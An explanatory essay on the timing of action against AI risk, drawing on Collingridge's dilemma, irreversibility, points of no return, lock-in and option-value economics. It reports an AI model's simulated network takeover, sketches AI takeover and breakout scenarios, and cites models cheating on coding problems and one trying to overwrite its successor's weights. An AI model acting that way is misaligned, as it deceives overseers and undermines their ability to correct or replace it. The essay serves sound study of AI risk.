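# When to act on AI risk: before or after the technology takes effect

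## The choice between acting early and acting late

People who want to prevent the serious harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause have to decide when to act as well as what to do. Early action comes before a capability exists or while it is little used, and late action comes once it is in wide use or after harm is visible. People who act early have poor information and may prepare for the wrong danger. Those who act late know more, but by then the technology may be hard to change or the damage practically impossible to undo.

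### A hacking capability at four stages

AI models that write code can also find flaws in other people's code. Defenders can repair these flaws, and attackers can exploit them. Testers measured this ability as it grew from negligible to serious in about two years.

In 2024 the best AI models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, as the UK government's AI Security Institute recalled in April 2026 (quoted in Computing, *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). Even then, software firms could fix old flaws, legislators could draft duties to report attacks, and governments could pay for tests of AI models' hacking skill. The British government did pay for such tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) says the institute has tracked these capabilities since 2023. But nobody could reliably predict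 when the danger would arrive. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months. Two newer models then went well beyond even the faster trend, The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, and it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

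One of those models was Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, under a programme named Project Glasswing, so a much stronger version of the capability existed but was little used. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explained the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers. HotHardware, in *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, reported more than 10,000 serious flaws after the first month and about 50 participating industry partners.

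Anyone deciding on access in April 2026 also knew more than before, because Claude Mythos's hacking ability had been measured. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges in the institute's hacking contests and took over a simulated corporate network, a 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results did not show how the model would fare against a company that was watching its network.

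Weaker versions of the same skill were already in wide use by then, so the stages describe a given level of ability better than "AI hacking" as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found underground markets selling ready-made AI attack tools and state-linked groups using models to write hacking code. It also cites a developer's November 2025 report of an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work. At this stage companies can still detect and ban malicious accounts, and defenders can use the same tools to patch faster. But once an attacker has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters anyone can copy), they can run it offline and its developer cannot recall it.

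After harm is visible, courts can compensate victims and legislators can work from actual cases, but experts may still disagree about how much of the harm AI caused. Bengio and colleagues cite a security firm's count in which ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose 87% in a year, yet they judge that AI's part in the growth of data theft and extortion was limited and probably secondary to other causes. Better detection can also increase the number of recorded attacks.

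### Four kinds of action

Acting on a risk includes doing safety research, spending money, slowing the technology, and making rules. In the hacking case, research would include better tests and automatic repair of flaws. Money would pay for that research, or for security at hospitals that cannot afford it. Slowing the technology would mean delaying a model's training or release, and rules would put duties on developers and users. Project Glasswing combined two of these, since Anthropic held back a release to make time for repairs.

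The best time to act may depend on the type of action. Some research must be done in sequence, which is a reason to start early, but early researchers may study a type of system that nobody ends up building. A donor can invest money and spend it later, but a researcher can't save a year of work time for later. Imposing a delay before a capability exists gives up benefits to avoid a danger that nobody can yet describe, while imposing one after the model is on thousands of private computers achieves little. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best models improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A law meant for the period of wide use may therefore need drafting before the capability exists. Someone can consistently want research now and regulation later, or the reverse.

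### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought that these two conditions are seldom met at the same time. Early on, people can control the technology but do not know enough to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

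Collingridge used the car as an example, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today it is easy to list these effects, but very hard to change them.

Collingridge based the first half of the dilemma on how technologies develop. A young technology is still changing, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that its effects show only as firms deploy it, scale it up and embed it in economic life. Drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, Collingridge also made a stronger claim. He argued that early decisions are made under ignorance, meaning that nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone assign a probability to each.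 If he is right, better forecasting methods will not solve the problem.

For the second half he had several reasons, which Genus and Stirling set out at length:

- Entrenchment: technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.
- Competition: rival firms or states concentrate on improving the same design and stop exploring others.
- Dogmatism: the interests behind an established technology shield it from criticism, often with the help of experts whom they commission.
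- Scale: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure can make a technology cheap to run and very expensive to correct. Collingridge's cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle.

He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners forecast generous growth in demand to be safe and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then use the extra supply, which makes the forecast appear to have been right.

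Much of this carries over to AI. Bengio and colleagues describe a few models that underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment, and governments that increasingly treat AI as strategically important. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can alter or withdraw it far faster than anyone could rebuild a power station, at least until customers depend on it.

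Since Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, he concentrated on the second half of the dilemma. He advised preferring "corrigible" decisions, meaning those where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where it does little damage, which they can soon repair. He recommended keeping several technical options alive, favouring small units over large ones, choosing low fixed costs where the cost of correction is unknown, and continuing to monitor after the decision. Part of the appeal is what economists call option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Anthropic's restricted release was more corrigible than publishing the model's parameters would have been, because the company could later widen or withdraw access.

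Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy's main objection builds on this admission. No developer can spend its whole budget on finding and correcting errors, so it has to decide how much to spend on corrigibility. That depends on how frequent and severe the errors will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy adds that when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route can be equally reasonable or better.

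This seems right about how much to pay for correctability. The argument is weaker when the correctable option costs about the same as the alternative, because choosing it then takes very little foresight. Croy argues that predictability is a matter of degree (the effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908) and that developers should still pursue some correctable options.

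People can disagree about how closely AI resembles the car of 1908. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas on global AI governance, argues that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, whereas space travel opened unknown territory. An AI-written phishing email is still fraud, but it is less clear whether existing law adequately covers a model that can break into a network with little human direction.

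*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two responses to Collingridge's dilemma. One is to keep regulation agile enough to follow new knowledge. The other is to try to predict early on the different futures a technology might bring, including which rules people in those futures would accept. The agile approach is close to Collingridge's own, while the predictive one attempts the early foresight he had given up on. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that where harm cascades through a complex system, a late intervention may not work even if it is well informed, so the case for robust intervention can weaken over time even as the evidence improves.

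### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society vulnerable.

Rules made early can miss later changes in the technology, and this has already happened. Some governance schemes decide which models need stricter risk management by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not capture.

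Evidence can also go out of date while policymakers wait for more of it. Early trials of whether AI helps novices with tasks related to biological weapons mostly found little or no effect, but they were small, and the models soon improved. A more recent trial found that models without safeguards gave substantial help compared with internet access alone. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

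The two accounts differ somewhat on the danger of delay. Collingridge worried that control would become slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues stress the harm that people may suffer while the evidence comes in, which could happen even with a technology that stayed easy to change. They also point out that some information is missing because developers do not share everything they know about their training data and internal tests, not only because the technology is new. Waiting will not by itself bring that information out. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open whether the loss of control or the harm in the meantime should weigh more.

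### Terms for weighing the two costs

Arguments about timing borrow a few terms from decision theory and economics. The figures below are invented.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If a precaution costs $1 million and removes a 5% chance of losing $100 million, its expected value is $4 million. Collingridge's claim about ignorance implies that nobody can calculate this for a young technology. Croy would reply that rough probabilities are often available.

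Marginal value is the value added by one more unit of effort, such as another researcher or another million dollars. Diminishing returns set in when each unit adds less than the one before, often because people do the easiest and most useful work first.

Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a steady hazard of 2% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is about 82%.

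Discounting gives a later benefit less weight than the same benefit today. At a rate of 3% a year, $100 due in ten years counts as about $74 now. Economists discount money partly because money received now can earn a return in the meantime, but philosophers disagree about whether a life saved in ten years should count for less than a life saved today.

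## What makes a change irreversible

Acting late is worst when nobody can repair the damage afterwards. Writers on AI risk often call such damage irreversible, but people use the word for things as different as a death, a technology that everyone relies on, and a law that could be repealed but never is. Only some of these are good reasons to act early.

### Three strengths of irreversibility

In the strictest sense, a change is irreversible if nobody could ever undo it. A person's death is the usual example. Few social changes clearly meet this definition, because nobody knows what later technology will allow.

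In a weaker sense, a change is irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) call such a change "practically irreversible" in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They build on a 2013 definition by Aviel Verbruggen with three conditions: the effects last a long time, revoking the change is impossible or extremely costly, and the change creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. One of their examples is the invention of nuclear weapons. States can dismantle warheads, but the knowledge of how to build them remains, and great powers have to take it into account in any conflict.

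A change is irreversible in the weakest sense when people could reverse it, but only with great harm or disruption. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone write that eliminating electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because healthcare and international trade depend on it. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is a milder case, since hardly anyone would switch to a better keyboard even though anyone can make one.

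When deciding when to act on AI, a change should count as irreversible if people couldn't undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available, or if undoing it would cost far more than preventing it. For example, if a $1 million precaution would have prevented damage that takes $500 million to repair, the damage counts as irreversible even though it can be repaired.

What people can undo also changes over time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that very advanced AI might reverse some things that now look permanent, such as the inequalities that colonialism left behind, though it might equally strengthen them.

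### Every act is irreversible in some respect

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) raises an objection to the idea of irreversibility. Time runs one way, so every loss is permanent in some respect. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how people describe it, and every act does if the description is narrow enough.

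Whether a change is irreversible depends on what someone would have to restore. If a company releases a dangerous model to the public, nobody can undo the period when it was available, but the company may well be able to make it unavailable again, and that is normally what matters.

Irreversibility is also different from severity. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but as Sunstein points out, it hardly justifies special precautions. A recession can ruin millions of people but eventually end. In an earlier paper, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed separate precautionary principles for irreversible harm and catastrophic harm. Under the first, regulators who lack information should pay to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst case. Many of the AI outcomes that people fear most would be both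 irreversible and catastrophic.

A change can last a long time and still be reversible. Countries keep many conventions for centuries because few people want to change them, and a government that wanted to could often do so within a few years.

Economists also use "irreversible" to describe sunk costs, meaning money that the spender cannot recover, such as money spent on advertising. A developer that has spent $100 million training a model has made an irreversible investment in this sense, but it can still get rid of the model by deleting it, as long as nobody else has a copy.

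### Four cases

Releasing a model's weights (its internal parameters) is one of the clearest examples of a practically irreversible change in AI, since nobody can recall the copies that strangers have downloaded. Theft has the same result, so *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends protecting weights with strong information security and preserving the ability to change how or whether developers deploy a system if serious problems emerge. An irreversible release may still do little harm if the model is weak or if software firms have already fixed the flaws it can find.

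Human extinction is irreversible in the strictest sense because no one would be left to attempt a repair, but it might not end civilisation permanently. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%, provided most other mammals survived. If none did, he thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. He reckons that if these successors would do as well as humans, the long-run value of preventing extinction might be 75% lower than people usually assume. These are guesses about hundreds of millions of years, and they don't lessen the loss to the people who would die. Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility fits that loss better, because it applies when something unique is gone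 and nothing else can replace it. He adds that a thing can be irreplaceable without being infinitely valuable.

An economy comes to depend on an AI system gradually. In the first year, a hospital can switch the system off and go back to its old procedures. After ten years, the staff who knew those procedures may have retired, and other hospitals may have built their own software around the system. Switching it off, once an inconvenience, would then be more like cutting off the electricity, even though nobody made an irreversible decision on any particular day. The hospital could slow this down by keeping its old procedures in working order, which costs money every year.

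A badly drafted law is in principle the most reversible of the four, because a legislature can repeal it. In practice, repeal is harder once firms have spent money on compliance and officials have built their work around the rules. Sunstein discusses a related argument by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about public projects that start without a proper environmental review. Breyer thought officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have only started, so a late review may make no difference. For similar reasons, a bad AI law will probably last longer than it should. It will often be expensive, but seldom irreversible as extinction is. However, the harm it does before repeal can be irreversible, for instance if it keeps a useful medical system from patients who then die.

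### The point of no return

People can lose the ability to prevent an outcome well before it happens. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, argued that people planning their work around a takeover should care about the day they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. This point of no return might come years before any AI holds political control.

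Kokotajlo gives three ways in which it could happen:

- A developer has built a superhuman AI and kept it confined, but nobody knows how to make such an AI safe. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to persuade them not to.
- Companies have built weaker AIs into the economy, and capabilities improve much faster than safety methods. So much money depends on the systems that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
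- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects will no longer take the risk seriously, although AI is not yet very capable at anything else.

The second example shows why an economy's dependence on AI could matter even if each AI system is harmless on its own. The people in the example wish they had done more safety research, or built a political movement while opposition was weaker.

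Suppose a disaster would become visible in ten years, the last chance to prevent it comes three years earlier, and the necessary research takes four years. The research then has to start within three years, when the danger may still look remote.

Nobody can observe a point of no return directly. Its date depends on which actions people would be able and willing to take, and political willingness can change quickly. Kokotajlo defines the point by what "we AI risk reducers" can achieve. In his second example, campaigners can no longer change the outcome, even though a government could still shut the systems down if it wanted to. He also allows that influence may fade over several years rather than in a day, and that the loss may already have begun.

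### The argument from a single critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, put a point of no return at the centre of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe that methods for making AI safe will have to work the first time they really matter. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the standard reasoning in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), where "alignment" means giving an AI motives that its makers would endorse. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* picks out two claims from Yudkowsky's earlier writing that complete it. Premise by premise, the argument runs roughly like this:

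1. At some point developers will build an AI that could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Carlsmith calls this position a decisive strategic advantage.
2. From then on, people's survival depends on what the AI chooses to do, because they can no longer stop it.
3. Developers will have tested their methods of shaping its choices only on AIs that people could still stop.
4. The change from safe to dangerous conditions is large, and success in the first may not carry over to the second.
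5. If the methods fail under dangerous conditions, nobody survives to correct them.

So the methods must work on the first AI with such an advantage, and on any later ones. The argument does not require the technical problem to be insoluble. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's earlier list of the difficulties, does not claim that alignment is impossible for people with 100 years and unlimited retries. He compares today's researchers to the early builders of neural networks, who used a complicated mathematical function that worked poorly in networks of many layers. Researchers took decades to discover, validate and popularise a much simpler function that worked better. He expects developers to be using the equivalent of the function that worked poorly on the first critical attempt.

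Gradualists reply that AI systems improve step by step, so developers will see many smaller failures first and can learn from them. Carlsmith gives this view some support, although he does not dismiss the danger. He observes that no existential threat allows humanity to learn from the final failure, so we can infer little about the odds from that feature alone. People also get only one chance to find out whether a new bottle of water contains a deadly poison, yet they drink it without worrying. Developers might catch an AI attempting a takeover and learn from that. Engineers also sometimes get complicated things right the first time by practising under similar conditions with less at stake, as they did with the moon landing.

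A 2025 plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a procedure based on this reply. Developers audit a model at several points during training, using many methods in parallel. If they find signs of misalignment, they quickly look for an approximate cause, rewind the later training as far as necessary and try again using what they have learned. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why the problem looks intractable.

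Defenders of the single-attempt argument think it holds even if AI progresses gradually. One of them, in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguished failures that people can observe from failure that "kills the observer". On this view, lessons from the first kind still have to hold for the second, however smooth the transition. The book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, adds that earlier failures are unlikely to be clear warnings. It lists several that have already happened, including models that cheated on coding problems and one that tried to overwrite its successor's weights.

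How much developers can learn from the earlier failures probably depends on the type of failure. If a model misunderstands instructions, the next, slightly stronger model will often misunderstand them in similar ways, and developers can fix the fault while that is still easy. If a model behaves well only because it could not win a conflict, developers learn much less from testing it while it is weak. Carlsmith singles out the possibility that AIs will work against people's attempts to learn their motives. This would also be a problem for the Anthropic procedure, because it stops when the model appears aligned.

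The first premise is also open to challenge. Carlsmith thinks it is not obvious that any single AI will ever be able to overpower everyone, and he wants people to prevent this by keeping power widely spread and defences strong. But defending against a superhuman AI hacker may require a superhuman AI defender, and in that case a group of AIs might succeed together where one could not. AIs could also overwhelm people without coordinating, if enough of them seized power at about the same time. If two AIs break out six months apart, people may have recovered from the first before the second, but this is much less likely if they break out a few days apart.

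Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *More Was Possible*, objects to its certainty. In a reply under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says the book argues that current techniques will necessarily fail, which is much harder to defend than the claim that they might. She would accept that there is "an unacceptably high chance" of everyone dying. Her objection seems right, but most of what the argument implies about timing still holds, because a substantial chance of a failure that nobody can correct is reason enough to do the relevant work beforehand.

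### Lock-in

Like extinction, a permanent regime or set of values might settle the long-term future, which writers on AI call lock-in. *Here Are The Pathways* uses the word for a feature of the world that stays stable for centuries or longer, and concedes that this is a bit vague. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature becomes locked in at a certain time if people could not tell beforehand how it would turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have any real chance. This definition covers rulers who could change course but never will. The test of practical irreversibility handles that case badly, because the ruler could undo the regime even though nobody else can.

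MacAskill argues that AI as capable as humans across the board (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) would make lock-in much easier. A dominant power could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution and put it in charge of AI police and soldiers. The power would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still followed the constitution. Lock-in could also come from rulers who never die, or from designing the preferences of new beings so that each generation keeps its predecessors' values. He expects events this century, mostly ones other than extinction or an AI takeover, to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future turns out to be.

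The effects of present decisions may not last, since even empires and religions that looked permanent have changed or disappeared. MacAskill answers that the causes of past upheaval, such as death, foreign rivals and new inventions, could come to an end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows only that upheaval can stop. His argument that it will stop soon relies on a rapid burst of AI-driven progress. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, a summary of the essay, he puts the chance that such an "intelligence explosion" starts within ten years at over 1 in 3.

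He also proposes that rulers could start locking in their power before the technology is complete, through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government secures itself for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure 40 more. The point of no return could then come well before anyone has the means of permanent control. The argument depends mainly on the doubling. If each step had a 95% chance of success (an invented figure), ten steps would cover 10,230 years, and the regime would have about a 60% chance of lasting that long. If it had to renew its power every ten years at the same odds, its chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. A sceptic can therefore accept that a government could secure the first 10 years but deny that this would help it secure a longer period next.

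The enforced constitution also works only if someone can give an AGI a precise goal and keep that goal fixed, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to do. If they are right, a would-be permanent ruler would lose control along with everyone else, though the AI might still lock in the future. *Weak point in most important century*, an older post on the blog Cold Takes, called lock-in a weak point in the blog's case for the importance of this century and described its earlier treatment of the subject as "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill has since described the mechanisms in more detail, but estimates of their probability still rest largely on judgement.

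### Irreversible losses from acting early

Precautions can do permanent harm too. Sunstein gives the example of a country that cuts its use of fossil fuels to limit climate change and relies more on nuclear power, which brings irreversible risks of its own. The money spent on the change also cannot be recovered. He concludes that people usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and have to compare the likelihood and size of the losses on each side.

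Delaying AI would also cause irreversible losses. If a pause holds back a medical discovery by five years, people in the future still get the treatment, but it comes too late for the patients who died waiting. Sunstein makes the same point about delaying oil drilling in Alaska by five years, which leaves the oil in the ground and loses only its earlier use. A short delay therefore gives up part of a benefit, while a permanent ban could give up nearly all of it. Sunstein also reports the argument that later generations will probably be richer and know more, so they may be better able to deal with a problem than the people who pay for early precautions.

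Early action can also entrench mistakes. MacAskill expects governments to have strong reasons to build surveillance systems during rapid AI progress, partly to stop catastrophes such as attacks with widely available biological weapons. The same systems could keep those governments in power. A global body set up to prevent an AI takeover might cause another kind of lock-in, especially if it used AI to enforce its rules.

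Some early measures may be better if they are hard to undo. Sunstein points out that people sometimes gain by giving up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast to resist the Sirens. A constitution works similarly, and a treaty limiting dangerous AI might too, since a government that can leave whenever it likes may leave just when it is most tempted to exceed the limit. But a treaty that is hard to leave is also hard to correct if the negotiators set the limit in the wrong place.

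## The value of waiting to learn

When acting early and acting late can both cause permanent losses, people may do better to wait until they know which loss is more likely. But some of the harm may happen while they wait. Economists worked out how to weigh the benefit of learning more against the harm from waiting, mostly in studies of wilderness and climate change, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

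### Option value

Suppose an AI company can gain 30 units of value by releasing a model's weights, but there is a 20% chance that the release does 100 units of irreversible harm. The expected harm is 20, so releasing now has an expected value of 10. Now suppose testers will know in a year whether the model is dangerous, and a year's delay cuts the gain to 25. If the company waits, it will release the model only if it is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 25 = 20. Waiting is therefore better, even though releasing now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

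In 1974, the economists Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in another article, found this effect in decisions with lasting consequences for the environment. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but one that builds the dam cannot get the wilderness back. If it expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, it should require a larger benefit from the dam before building it. An irreversible step can still be justified if the gain is large enough. In the release example, the gain has to exceed 80 instead of 20 (if a year's delay always causes a loss of 5), so a company that stood to gain 90 should release the model at once.

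Economists call this extra value of keeping a choice open "quasi-option value". The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If testers would learn nothing in the year, the company would lose 5 by waiting. If it could recall every copy before any harm was done, it could release the model now and withdraw it later.

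### Prevention now or later

For the company, being careful and waiting are the same thing. They come apart when the step that people cannot take back is a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and fully prevents a harm of 100, which has a probability of 0.2. People can also wait until they know whether the danger is real and then pay the 10, but by then the precaution prevents only a fraction q of the harm. (The example leaves out discounting.)

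Acting now costs 10 for certain, and never acting costs 20 in expectation. If people wait, there is a 0.8 chance that they find no danger and pay nothing. There is a 0.2 chance that the danger is real, in which case they pay 10 and suffer the part of the harm that they can no longer prevent. The expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × [10 + 100(1 − q)] = 22 − 20q.

This is less than 10 only if q exceeds 0.6. In general, if prevention costs C, the harm is H and its probability is p, waiting is better when

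q > 1 − C(1 − p)/(pH).

The formula holds as long as late action is still worth its price, which here means that q is at least 0.1.

| Fraction still preventable (q) | Expected cost of waiting | Acting now is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.50 |

The last column shows that the probability of danger needed to justify acting now rises as late action becomes more effective. If people had to act now or never, the precaution would be worth taking at any probability above 0.1. If late action can still prevent nine-tenths of the harm, they should take the precaution now only if they think the danger is more likely than not.

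The same figures give the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is expected to turn out because people learn something before making it. If they could learn the truth today, they would pay the 10 only when they needed to, at an expected cost of 2 instead of 10, so the information is worth 8. People who wait get the same information, but they lose 20(1 − q) in harm that they can no longer prevent. At q = 0.9 that loss is 2, so waiting gains them 6. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed for land development that option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole, although some of the paper's conclusions need modifying when people can develop part of the land.

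### Two irreversible losses

People in this example have a reason to wait, because they cannot recover the 10 they spend on a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. They also have a reason to act early, because they cannot undo the harm that late action fails to prevent.

Climate economists have studied this conflict. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described it as a choice between emitting less today to avoid lasting damage and investing less in pollution control to avoid buying equipment that turns out to be wasted. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes an earlier model of Kolstad's in which the pollution is permanent. If none of the cost of control is sunk, faster learning means society should emit less at the start. Uncertainty can raise or lower early emissions once some of the cost is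 sunk.

In a numerical example from *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001), a government can spend $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year now, and in ten years this figure will become either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting today by $0.5 billion. But the government could wait ten years and act only if the damage turns out to be high. Acting today would avoid $1.243 billion in pollution damage but give up the chance, worth $1.330 billion, to save the money, so waiting is better by $87 million.

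A small change in the assumptions reverses the answer. In the first version, 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% does, the damage lasts longer and acting today is better by $162 million. Acting today is also better, by $98 million, if the government could cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90% of its cost. Similarly, in the example with a cost of 10, if people could get half the money back on learning that there was no danger, acting early would cost them 6 on average, and waiting would be better only if q exceeded 0.8. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) also suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

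Pindyck also found that a wider range of possible damage favours waiting. If the two possible figures are $0 and $40, the average is still $20, but waiting is now better by $506 million. He calls this a "good news principle". A government that waits and gets bad news pays for the policy anyway, so it saves the cost only when the news is good, and it saves more when the news is very good.

In another version, the government can act at any time and the pollutant never disappears. Under Pindyck's main assumptions about uncertainty, the benefits must still be more than twice the cost before the government should act. He explained in the 1998 paper that the threshold is high, even though the damage is permanent, because adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period.

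This explanation does not fit every AI risk well. A month's delay in climate policy adds one month's emissions to a stock that took more than a century to build up. During a month's delay in securing a model's weights, someone may steal them, and q then falls almost to zero at once. Pindyck's result fits gradual harms better, such as an economy's growing dependence on AI systems. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) describes two thresholds that guide policy when environmental and economic irreversibilities are both present. For AI, the counterpart of an environmental threshold would be a point of no return.

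### When the expectation of learning favours caution

Expecting to learn more can justify keeping more options open now, but it doesn't always. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out when it does. He compared two decisions that start with the same uncertainty but differ in how much people will learn before they choose again. He defined "more information" as information that leaves every possible user at least as well off.

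If an irreversible step is all or nothing, the prospect of better information can only strengthen the case for waiting. People who have already taken the step can't use what they learn later, so the information adds nothing to the value of taking it. Releasing a model's weights is close to this case.

Epstein also considered a planner who can turn some farmland into highways today and more later, but can never turn highways back into farmland. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave today. An unpaved field is valuable if farming turns out to matter, and the planner can still pave it if not, so better information can raise the value of leaving it unpaved but not lower it.

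In general, whether better information calls for a larger or smaller first choice depends on how much a slightly larger first choice would improve the best result people can expect later. This improvement varies with what people will then believe. If it is a convex function of those beliefs (it curves upwards), better information calls for a larger first choice, and if it is concave, for a smaller one. If it is neither, the answer depends on the particular information. For the spare field, the function is flat at zero and then rises, so it is convex.

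The rule can also go against caution. In another of Epstein's cases, a person divides their wealth over three periods and learns more about the return on savings before the second. Spending is irreversible, yet the prospect of learning does not always make people spend less at first. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain why in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. People who care mainly about total consumption save more so that they can profit if the return is high. Those who want steady consumption know that better information will help them use their savings better later, so they spend more now to even out their consumption.

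Researchers dispute how often such exceptions matter. Epstein found another ambiguous case in a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Narain and colleagues reply that he hadn't settled which choice was more flexible. Buying few machines gives the firm a wider range of output to choose from later if workers can easily replace machines, but if they can't, the firm gets a wider range by buying many. They regard the savings case as rather special and think the link between learning and flexibility holds widely. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives as a condition for this link that information becomes more valuable as people have more flexibility to use it.

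Spending money early on AI risk may preserve more flexibility than waiting. A government that hires AI testers now cannot recover their salaries, which is a reason to wait, but it can respond to warnings it would otherwise have missed.

In the example where early prevention costs 10, the prospect of learning more is a reason to wait. If people don't expect to learn more, they should pay the 10, because never acting costs 20. But if they will learn the truth from a warning that arrives in time to prevent 90% of the harm, they should keep the money for now.

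### A warning that may come too late

Let d be the chance that, if the danger is real, people find out in time to act. If they don't, they suffer the whole harm of 100 and never pay for the precaution. When late action can still prevent 90% of the harm, the expected cost of waiting becomes

0.2 × [20d + 100(1 − d)] = 20 − 16d.

Waiting is better than acting now only if d, the chance of a timely warning, exceeds 0.625. If that chance is even, waiting costs 12 and acting now costs 10. In the earlier result, waiting at q = 0.9 cost only 4. Even if late action could prevent all of the harm, d would have to exceed about 0.56 for waiting to be better.

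Whether people act on a warning matters as much as whether it arrives in time. If a warning has a 0.8 chance of arriving in time and governments have a 0.75 chance of acting on it, the chance of both is 0.6, which is too low to justify waiting. Waiting may therefore be a mistake even when each step is likely. False alarms also make waiting less valuable, because they lead people to take precautions they don't need.

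Waiting therefore pays only under four conditions:

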